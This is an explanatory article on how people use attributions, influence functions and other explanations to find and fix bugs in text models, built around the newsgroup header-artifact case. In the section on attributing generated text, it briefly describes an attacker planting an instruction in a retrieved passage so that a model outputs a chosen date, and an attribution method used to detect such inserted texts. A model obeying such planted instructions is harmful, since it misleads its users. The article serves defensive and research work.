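# How people use explanations to find and fix bugs in language models

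## What a model bug is, and how fixing one differs from fixing software

In explanation-based human debugging, a person looks at an explanation of why a machine-learning model behaves as it does and points out what is wrong with those reasons. The developers, or a program they have written, then change the model accordingly. Researchers have tried this on text-processing models since at least 2009. People need this method because a trained model can go wrong even when its code has no mistakes.

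*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a well-known example, a classifier trained to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity by the words they contain. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of posts to internet discussion groups. The classifier got 94% of the posts held out from training right. The researchers then applied their own method, LIME, which scores each word by how much it contributed to a prediction. The words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier could still use the names of frequent posters. Its accuracy was 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, split evenly between the classes, where random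 guessing would give 50%.

### What counts as a bug

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a model bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. "Contamination" is a loose word, but they pin it down by where it enters. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$, where $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for their labels. Prediction then computes $y_{\text{test}} = f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$. Data contamination sits in $X_{\text{train}}$ or $Y_{\text{train}}$. Model contamination sits in $\theta$, for instance when faulty code resets trained weights to their starting values, and test-time contamination sits in $x_{\text{test}}$. The newsgroup classifier is a case of

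$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta} L(X_{\text{spurious artifact}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta),$$

where the optimisation works exactly as it should, on inputs that carry an artifact: a feature of the dataset that happens to go with a label without being a reason for it. The part of the definition about associations matters here. Most of this classifier's predictions on newsgroup posts are correct, and only the basis for them is bad.

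Other researchers use the word more narrowly. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) treats bugs as implementation errors, which developers can remove by writing a machine-checked proof that the program matches its mathematics. The newsgroup classifier could have such a proof and still rely on headers. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) define a training-set bug as a flaw in the data that harms learning. Their algorithm starts from a few items that someone has verified and looks for the smallest set of label changes that makes the retrained model get those items right. The newsgroup case fits this definition, but changing labels is not the right fix, because the posts labelled as atheist did come from the atheism group. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of the field by Lertvittayakumjorn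 and Toni (2021), where NLP stands for natural language processing, mentions that Cadamuro and colleagues (2016) define a bug as a particularly damaging or inexplicable test error. The survey itself adopts the definition of Adebayo and colleagues.

"Debugging" is ambiguous too. Some researchers use it to mean finding the causes of a model's errors. Others, including Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, insist that it must also fix or reduce those errors. What counts as evidence depends on the definition. For example, Adebayo and colleagues discuss both diagnosing and fixing errors, but their experiments test only diagnosis.

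Most of the bugs in the research literature have one of four sources. The most common is natural artifacts, which ten of the fifteen studies in the 2021 survey dealt with. Five of the fifteen used the 20 Newsgroups dataset, where even punctuation can reveal a class because its authors had their own writing habits. The second source is too little training data, which can lead a model to learn coincidences that a larger sample would have diluted. The third is wrong labels, which teach the model wrong associations directly. The fourth is test data that comes from a different source than the training data, so that a model may fail on it after doing well on data like its own. These errors are just as real for people who have to use the predictions, although one could argue that a model is not defective just because someone applies it to material it was never built for. Researchers also like to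 use small samples, wrong labels and test data from other sources because they can create these problems deliberately when a dataset has no strong artifact of its own.

### Five steps of ordinary debugging

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, divide software debugging into finding the statements responsible for a failure, understanding the root cause, and working out how to change the code. The programmer normally reproduces the failure first and runs the tests afterwards. In one bug from their experiment, a square block in a version of Tetris rose up the screen whenever a player tried to rotate it, because the program had a wrong setting for the number of orientations a square can have.

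Anyone can reproduce the Tetris failure in seconds and recognise it as a failure, because a square block should look the same after turning. A classifier's output on a post is just as easy to reproduce but harder to judge, because nobody has a full specification of what the model should do. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argue that this is to be expected, because people need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic. Breck, Cai and colleagues, also at Google, had the same problem when they drew up tests for production systems, since it is hard to specify a model's predictions in advance. A single wrong prediction is therefore weak evidence of a bug. At 94% accuracy, the newsgroup classifier misfiles about one post in seventeen, and some of those posts may just be difficult.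 A correct prediction can also be an instance of the bug, if the classifier based it on the word "Posting".

The next step in fixing ordinary software is to find the faulty line, but the newsgroup classifier has none. Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018) contrasts conventional programs, whose function people write in code, with neural networks, whose function is in weights learned from the data. The classifier's training code is sound and would produce a better classifier from better data. No single training example is at fault either, since each post that contains "Posting" can be genuine and correctly labelled. The fault is the proportion of 99 to 1, which is not a property of any one post. It is also easy to miss by reading. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that participants in an earlier study did not notice the serious problems in 20 Newsgroups even after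 looking at many mistakes, and that several researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. Without a faulty line to find, people can use a list of the most influential words, although it locates the problem in the input and not in the model.

A programmer can investigate a suspicious statement by printing the values of variables, following dependencies through the code and running the program again with other inputs. People can inspect a model's weights too, but these are numbers without names. Explanations of complex models are usually approximations, so they can differ in faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model really computes. Someone stepping through source code seldom has to worry about that. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues state that a good fit there implies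 nothing about the model as a whole. Even a perfectly faithful list of the words that influenced a prediction gives only part of the cause, because the reader has to know that "Posting" belongs to a message header and has nothing to do with religion.

The Tetris bug can be fixed locally, by correcting the setting. Sculley and colleagues explain why trained models can rarely be fixed this way. In a model with input features $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, a change in the distribution of $x_1$ may change the weights or the use of all the other $n-1$ features. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to learning settings, data selection and practically every other adjustment. Removing the headers from the newsgroup posts was a change of this kind, and it left a classifier that relied on authors' names.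 Dividing the work among several models does not avoid the problem. If a system combines their predictions, improving one model can make the whole system less accurate, because the errors that remain may coincide more often with those of the other models.

Fixing a model differs from fixing software only in degree. Patches to ordinary programs can also break other things, and some simple models allow local repairs. A Naive Bayes text classifier keeps a separate weight for each word, so a person can lower one word's weight without retraining the model, though the change affects every document that contains the word.

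Last, the programmer runs the tests. If a test passed before the patch and fails after it, that is a sign that the patch broke something. Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, so the test data contain the same artifacts. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the features that do not generalise from the posts, trained a second classifier on the edited posts, and compared it with the first.

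| Test material | Trained on the original posts | Trained on the cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Web pages on religion and atheism | 57.3% | 69.0% |

The repair lowered the model's score on the standard test. It improved the score only on the web pages, which the researchers had collected because they already knew that newsgroup scores overstated how well the model worked. A developer who does not suspect the bug has no reason to look for such a test.

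Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether a fix worked. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) describes models whose behaviour in deployment varies from one training run to the next, even after their developers have dealt with the known problems in the data. So when a retrained model behaves differently, the fix may not be the reason, and a good test score doesn't guarantee that everything outside the test has stayed the same. *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) counts 13 main challenges, from domain-specific data processing to the difficulty of understanding models and training, and finds a wide gap in machine learning generally between identifying problems and resolving them in practice.

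### Debugging aids in ordinary software

Software at least has a faulty line to point at, but pointing programmers to it helps less than one would expect. Parnin and Orso gave graduate students a tool that ranked a program's statements by suspicion, based on which statements ran in failing and passing tests. The students had up to 30 minutes to fix the Tetris bug and another 30 for a harder one in a library that reads XML files. In the main comparison, with 24 students, the Tetris task took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the tool and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, a difference that chance could explain. Only the ten strongest programmers, who finished both tasks, were clearly faster on Tetris with the tool (8:51 against 14:28), and it gave them no advantage on the XML task. In a follow-up with ten more students, moving the faulty XML statement from position 83 on the list to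 position 16 did not speed up the work either.

This may be because participants could look at the faulty statement without yet seeing what was wrong with it. In the log files, ten participants in the main comparison clicked on that statement, and nine of them kept using the tool, for another ten minutes on average. The tool may also have improved the repairs. Several students without it fixed the failure but not the fault, rewriting the rotation code so that the block stopped rising and leaving the wrong setting in place. None of the students who used the tool to fix the bug proposed such a repair. A developer can make the same kind of incomplete repair to a model by correcting its answer on one post and leaving the association with headers intact.

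This study was small and used two bugs, and other studies have had better results. Parnin and Orso cite an experiment on Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer ask why something on the screen looks the way it does and traces the answer back through the code. Twenty people worked on two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, and those with Whyline finished in half the time.

Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, asked 103 people recruited online to each repair one short Python program. Some got the standard error message, and others got a language model's rewrite of it, either as brief practical advice or as a longer explanation with more context. People found the rewritten messages easier to deal with, especially the brief ones. Among the more proficient participants, 68% fixed the program with the standard message, 82% with the brief rewrite and 90% with the longer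 one. Among the less proficient, the figures were 46%, 54% and 42%. None of the gains in fix rate or repair time was statistically significant.

I would not read this as proof that the messages were useless.

Only about 22 of the more proficient participants saw each kind of message, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The programs were short and artificial, and the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was small. Moraru and colleagues also cite a large randomised study in which messages from GPT models reduced repeated attempts. Their own results still show that how much people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them fix anything.

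### The loop of explanation, feedback and update

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a three-step workflow for trained models. People receive explanations of the model, they give feedback on them, and developers use the feedback to update the model. Developers can do this once or repeat it, with new explanations after each update.

Ribeiro and colleagues followed this pattern when they tried to repair the newsgroup classifier. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw ten posts, with the ten most influential words in each, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all.

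Each step can be done in several ways. An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. Feedback can be words to ignore, corrected labels, new importance scores or a verdict on something the model has learned internally. To update the model, developers can adjust its parameters directly, improve the training data and retrain, or change the training process to favour the reasons people endorse. Compared with software debugging, the explanation takes the place of the faulty line and the person's knowledge takes the place of the missing specification, but the loop has no equivalent of the test suite. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that repeated local corrections can make the model worse overall, so someone still has to check how each update affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

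Debugging a model involves a developer, who trains the model and organises the debugging, and a feedback provider, who inspects the explanations and comments on them. One person often does both, particularly before release. When the developer lacks the necessary knowledge, someone else provides the feedback. For example, a team that builds a classifier for medical records may need doctors to judge the classifier's reasons. After release, end users can provide feedback too. An email program that suggests folders could show why it chose one and let the user object. A routine that the developers wrote beforehand would then update the model without anyone checking. When end users provide the feedback, developers also have to consider the users' trust and frustration, which matter less when the feedback comes from colleagues.

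### What the 2021 survey covered

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni started with a few influential papers, then followed the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. They also ran 16 keyword searches, took the top 100 results from each, and manually checked the 234 papers that appeared in at least two searches. They excluded work that revealed bugs without fixing them, debugged models without using explanations, or fell outside language processing, which left 15 studies.

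All fifteen studies used English data. Thirteen dealt with text classification, and one of those also covered questions about images. Of the other two, one dealt with questions about tables and the other with whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers favored classification because lay people can easily say which words should matter to the topic of an email, whereas parsing or translation calls for linguists. This focus limits what the results can show. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to make mistakes because they rely on shortcuts in sentence structure, and marking single words may do little to correct that.

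Only two of the fifteen studies used pre-trained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are early and small by present standards. Five used Naive Bayes. Seven studies selected their participants individually, three hired crowd workers, four simulated the feedback without people, and one did not report where its feedback came from. The survey also cites a criticism by Lakkaraju and colleagues that the bugs in such experiments are often too easy, because simple preprocessing, such as deleting punctuation and names, would have removed them.

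### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, propose a direct measure that they call debugging utility:

$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the chance that people repair a model's error when they can see the explanation, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the chance when they cannot. A value of 0.2 means that people fix 20 more errors in every hundred when they have the explanation. Zero means the explanation made no difference, and a negative value means people did worse with it. The same subtraction works for the Python experiment, with the standard error message as the comparison. The longer rewrites score 0.22 for the more proficient participants and −0.04 for the less proficient, but both figures are very uncertain because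 the groups were small.

The subtraction matters because people can often repair a model without any explanation, as when a developer who knows newsgroups decides to delete the headers. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an alternative measure, the change in a model's test performance after debugging. This shows whether the model improved, but not whether the explanation was the reason. It also depends heavily on the test data. For the cleaned newsgroup classifier, the change is −5.4 percentage points on newsgroup posts and +11.7 on the web pages. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, most existing work either compares performance before and after debugging or compares variants of a single method, so debugging utility is seldom available from published results.

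Debugging utility counts the errors that people fix but not the ones their repairs introduce, which may be many in an entangled model. Its value also depends on whether "fixed" means that the answer was corrected or that the association was. The same explanation can be clear to an interpretability specialist and opaque to a doctor, or the reverse, so Barez and colleagues caution that participants' expertise can confound the result.

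## How explanations are computed and what they can locate

Most explanations in debugging studies are attributions, which score each word of an input for its contribution to the output. If "Posting" has the highest score, a reader will probably conclude that the model relies on that word and that the prediction would change without it. Whether those conclusions are correct depends on the scoring method. Other explanations consist of training examples, rules or ordinary sentences, and each kind fails to reveal some bugs.

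### Scoring the words in an input

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on an input $x$, such as its score for the atheism class on a newsgroup post. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word and runs the model again. The score of word $i$ is

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the post without that word. A post of 200 different words takes 201 runs. The result is an exact measurement, but only of what happens when that one word goes and all the others stay.

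LIME, the method from the newsgroup study, deletes many words at once. Ribeiro and colleagues represent each altered copy of a post as a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word that is still there. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the post, each with a random subset of its words.
2. Run the model on each copy $z$ and record $f(z)$.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance between texts, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar.
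4. Fit a linear function $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$, in which at most $K$ words have a nonzero weight, by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$.

The weights $w_i$ are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the model's parameters, and with 5,000 copies it explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested it on simple models that used at most ten words per prediction, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of them. A procedure that removed words one at a time did poorly on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

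Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the words to an empty post in random order and noting how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

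$F$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and a base value must sum to the output, and an absent word must score zero. The third property, consistency, means that if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score must not fall. LIME's usual weighting does not guarantee all three, but the paper gives a weighting that makes the same kind of regression yield Shapley values. Exact computation involves every subset of the words, and twenty words have over a million subsets, so the paper's method, SHAP, normally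 relies on samples.

For neural networks there is a cheaper route through the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

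$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For text, the baseline can replace the numbers that represent each word inside the network with zeros. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough, no matter how long the text is.

### Two small models

Suppose an invented classifier scores posts for atheism with

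$$f = 3a + e - 0.5c,$$

where $a$, $e$ and $c$ are 1 if the post contains an author's name, "evidence" and "church" respectively, and 0 otherwise. A post with all three scores 3.5. Deleting the name lowers this to 0.5, so its leave-one-out score is 3, and the other two words get 1 and −0.5. Shapley values are the same, because no word's effect depends on which others are present. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros also agree, because the gradient is constant, and LIME's line fits the copies perfectly if it may use all three words. Whichever method a debugger picks, the author's name outweighs everything else.

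The scores differ only because of the choice of baseline. SHAP compares a word's presence with its average presence in the data, so if the name occurs in 20% of posts, its score is $3 \times (1 - 0.2) = 2.4$, and it still ranks first.

Now suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two artifacts is present, say a header word $a$ or an author's name $b$, so that $f = \max(a, b)$. The post contains both, so the output is 1.

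| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, copies closer to the original weighted more | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Deleting only the header word or only the name doesn't change the output, because the other artifact remains. Someone debugging with leave-one-out would therefore miss both. Shapley values average each artifact's credit over the orders in which the two can be added. The first one added gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0, so each artifact's Shapley value is one half.

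The gradient of the maximum is undefined where $a = b$, and integrated gradients follow a line from the baseline that runs exactly there. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that for networks with such functions, the scores match those of smooth approximations, which split the credit evenly.

LIME's result depends on how it weights the copies. In the last row, the original has a weight of 1, copies missing one artifact have 0.5, and the copy missing both has 0.1. The artifacts' effect appears only in the copy missing both, so the more weight LIME puts on copies close to the original, the closer its result is to that of leave-one-out.

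The Shapley values locate both artifacts, but they don't predict what a repair will do. Removing the header word would not change the output, although its score of 0.5 could suggest that the output would halve. Deleting a word from one post also tests only the existing model, whereas deleting it from the training data and retraining produces a different model, which may pick up something else, as the newsgroup classifier did with authors' names.

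Even the reasonable methods can give different answers. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

### Attribution on models that generate text

A language model writes a whole response, so there is no single class score to explain. Researchers usually hold the response fixed and measure how its probability changes when they change the prompt. They also tend to score whole sentences or passages, because a prompt may include dozens of retrieved documents. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The prompt had included a joke comment from Reddit, which someone debugging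 the response would want to find.

Removing one passage at a time can miss a passage that influenced the answer if another passage supports the same answer. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt with two passages that both support the answer "April 22, 2025" to a question about a television series. One is a genuine statement, and the other is an instruction to output that date, planted by an attacker. Removing either one barely changes the probability of the answer. Testing each passage alone avoids this problem but fails when the answer needs two passages together, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Shapley values handle both cases but require a lot of computation. TracLLM reduces the computation by scoring groups of passages, keeping the highest-scoring groups, splitting them in half and repeating until single passages remain. In one test it found 89% of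 the malicious texts that an attack had inserted.

Sometimes the second source of an answer is the model's training data rather than the prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on a set of cybersecurity documents and then supplied passages from those documents as context. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after this training. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They also adapted the methods to distinguish passages the model had trained on from new ones. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

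A lower score is correct if the question is what would happen without the passage, because the trained model does depend less on it. But someone debugging the model may be wrong to read a low score as "irrelevant". As Trinh and colleagues point out, removing a passage from the prompt does not remove the knowledge from the weights. This is the $\max(a,b)$ case again, where $a$ is the passage and $b$ is the knowledge in the weights, which changing the prompt cannot remove.

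A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a passage's measured contribution may vary from run to run. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), storing and reusing each response restores the mathematical properties of Shapley values, but may make the model seem more consistent to users than it is. Sampling repeatedly avoids this problem but takes more computation.

Models also write out intermediate reasoning, and a passage in the prompt affects the answer partly through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each generated step to the earlier text it depends on, then follows the links from the answer back to the prompt. In tests on two question sets and two models with 8 billion parameters, this method did better than attributing the answer directly to the prompt in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

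### Tracing a prediction to training examples

A word score cannot show where the model picked up an association. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, make this objection to word highlighting as a debugging tool: it can show which inputs mattered, but not why. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics, score training examples instead. They estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

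$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $z$ is a training example with its label, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test example, $L$ is the loss and $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the training-loss gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on $z$ fastest. Giving $z$ more weight pushes the parameters the opposite way.
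- $H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the average of the loss's second derivatives over all $n$ training examples. It measures how strongly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place, so its inverse allows more movement where there is less resistance.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ is the test-loss gradient, which converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the test loss.

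For a model with one parameter, a test gradient of 2, a training gradient of −3 and a Hessian of 4, the influence of the training example is $-2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times (-3) = 1.5$. The influence is positive, so giving the example more weight would raise the test loss, which makes the example harmful for this prediction. Removing the example changes its weight by $-1/n$, so with 1,000 training examples the test loss would fall by about 0.0015.

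The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. Koh and Liang tested the predictions on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by retraining it without each of 500 examples, one at a time. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Neural networks don't meet the derivation's assumptions, so researchers add a damping term that makes the Hessian invertible.

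Han and colleagues tested whether influence scores were still useful on BERT. For a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence on a prediction (in their sign convention, the examples that support it) and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6% on average, but barely changed when they removed a random 10% instead. For film-review sentiment, the drops were 6.0% and 1.7%.

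Their examples show a kind of bug that word scores handle badly, because no single highlighted word could reveal it. The model judged correctly that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training examples that most supported this judgment included a pair of identical sentences and the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". The sentences in each pair share words, which suggests that the model treats overlap as a sign that one sentence follows from the other.

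Influence functions are best at finding wrong labels, because each mislabelled example is a fault that someone can correct. Relabelling experiments rely on this. The newsgroup bug is harder to find because no single post is at fault, so someone who reads the ten most influential posts still has to notice the header they share.

The other difficulty is scale. The number of entries in a Hessian is the square of the number of parameters, so researchers can use influence functions on large language models only with approximations. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that they have done so on models with 50 billion parameters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), for example, uses a structured, damped approximation of the Hessian and rescales the scores so that sentences with large gradients do not dominate. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) drops the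 Hessian altogether, arguing that for deep networks it has no inverse even in theory. *LoRIF* (2026) points out that storing or recomputing a gradient for every training example is a separate bottleneck. Because influence scores on large models are approximate, the examples they identify still need to be checked.

### Rules and written explanations

Adversarial rules describe small edits that change a model's predictions. For example, replacing "isn't" with "is not" might often flip the answer. Such a rule covers many inputs and exposes a definite weakness, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that it does not explain how the rest of the model works.

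Language models can also generate written explanations of their answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, explain and then predict, or learn to do both together. In all three, the explanation is itself generated text and may have little to do with what produced the answer. A common check is to insert a word into the input that changes the prediction and see whether the new explanation mentions it. Critics argue that this tests only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other, since the answer and the explanation could still come from different computations.

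*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies a similar check to models that state which outside information they relied on. It counts omissions, where the statement leaves out information that influenced the answer, and false attributions, where the statement includes information that had no influence. Omissions are worse for someone debugging the model because they hide the artifact, while false attributions waste time on something harmless.

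### One prediction or the whole model

Each attribution above is a local explanation because it concerns one input. The linear classifier's three weights are also a global explanation because they describe its behaviour on every post. Complex models have no such summary. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni argue that global explanations of these models can hardly show details in a form people understand, so subtler bugs escape notice. FIND, a debugging tool that uses only global explanations, worked better on gender bias than on a less obvious shift between types of product. Newer techniques such as sparse autoencoders look for recognisable patterns inside the network, which gives finer detail but leaves many more items to inspect.

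A local explanation has the opposite weakness, because it covers only one input. In the $\max(a,b)$ model, leave-one-out misses the bug on a post with both artifacts, but on a post with only the header, it gives the header word the full score of 1. Reading explanations of more posts would uncover the bug, unless the two artifacts always occur together.

The number of posts a reader needs to see depends on how common the artifact is. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, so a random sample of ten would miss it only 8% of the time. The same sample would miss an artifact that occurs in 2% of posts 82% of the time, and a reader would need 149 posts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Crowd workers in the newsgroup study spent 3.6 minutes on ten posts, so 149 posts would take nearly an hour at their pace.

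Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this effort by choosing which posts to show. They run LIME on every post and give each word an importance that grows with its total weight across all the explanations. They then pick posts one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered. This procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best achievable coverage. It saves the reader from seeing the same words repeatedly, but it favours common words, so it may miss a rare artifact.

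Other researchers show only the wrong predictions, which is efficient for finding errors but skips the posts that a model gets right for a bad reason. A middle course is to explain a group of predictions at once, such as all the posts that the model wrongly assigned to one class. As of 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no debugging study that had tried this.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

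Plausibility is how sensible an explanation looks to people. Sun treats it as separate from faithfulness, and the two can conflict. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with those human annotators consider relevant. Agreement with annotators is a poor way to choose a debugging method. If a model relies on "Posting", a faithful explanation will look wrong, and a method that highlights "God" instead will agree better with the annotators while hiding the bug.

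Researchers commonly measure faithfulness with two tests. In a comprehensiveness test, they delete the highlighted words and check that the model's confidence drops. In a sufficiency test, they keep only the highlighted words and check that the prediction stays the same. In the $\max(a,b)$ example, highlighting just the header word passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the author's name remains and keeps the model's confidence high. Highlighting both the header word and the author's name passes both tests.

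These tests can mislead because a post with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in confidence may only reflect the strangeness of the text. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test that distinguished between the effects of deletion, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to formal requirements instead.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes another approach and trains the model on altered inputs. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the input and the model was trained on changes of that kind. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a problem in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its score. If a method gives every word a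 high score, these tests keep more of the text, so the method can look more faithful without being any better at picking out the words that matter.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used scores can be no better than guessing for a task close to debugging: deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores sum to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline,

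$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X),$$

where $\mu$ describes the baseline inputs. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

An example with one feature shows where the problem comes from. If the feature has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness fixes its score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The score is 1, although small changes around the actual value don't affect the output. Now suppose the output starts at 1, falls to 0 when the feature reaches 0.5, and climbs back to 1. The score is 0, although the output is sensitive to small changes around the actual value, which are the changes the user cares about.

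The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks are. Now suppose a user looks at the score and decides between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input. Let specificity be the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

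$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip, with a chance of one half for each, already reaches this limit.

A worst case over all possible models might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets (five tabular and three image). SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

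None of the datasets was text, and the theorem does not cover features that are simply present or absent, such as words. The researchers expect it to extend only to features with more than a few values. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a high score means the model is sensitive to a feature, but it does not prove that word scores are useless. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is more relevant to artifacts that occur together. It proves that one score per feature can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups instead. In the $\max(a,b)$ example, the pair would get a score of 1.

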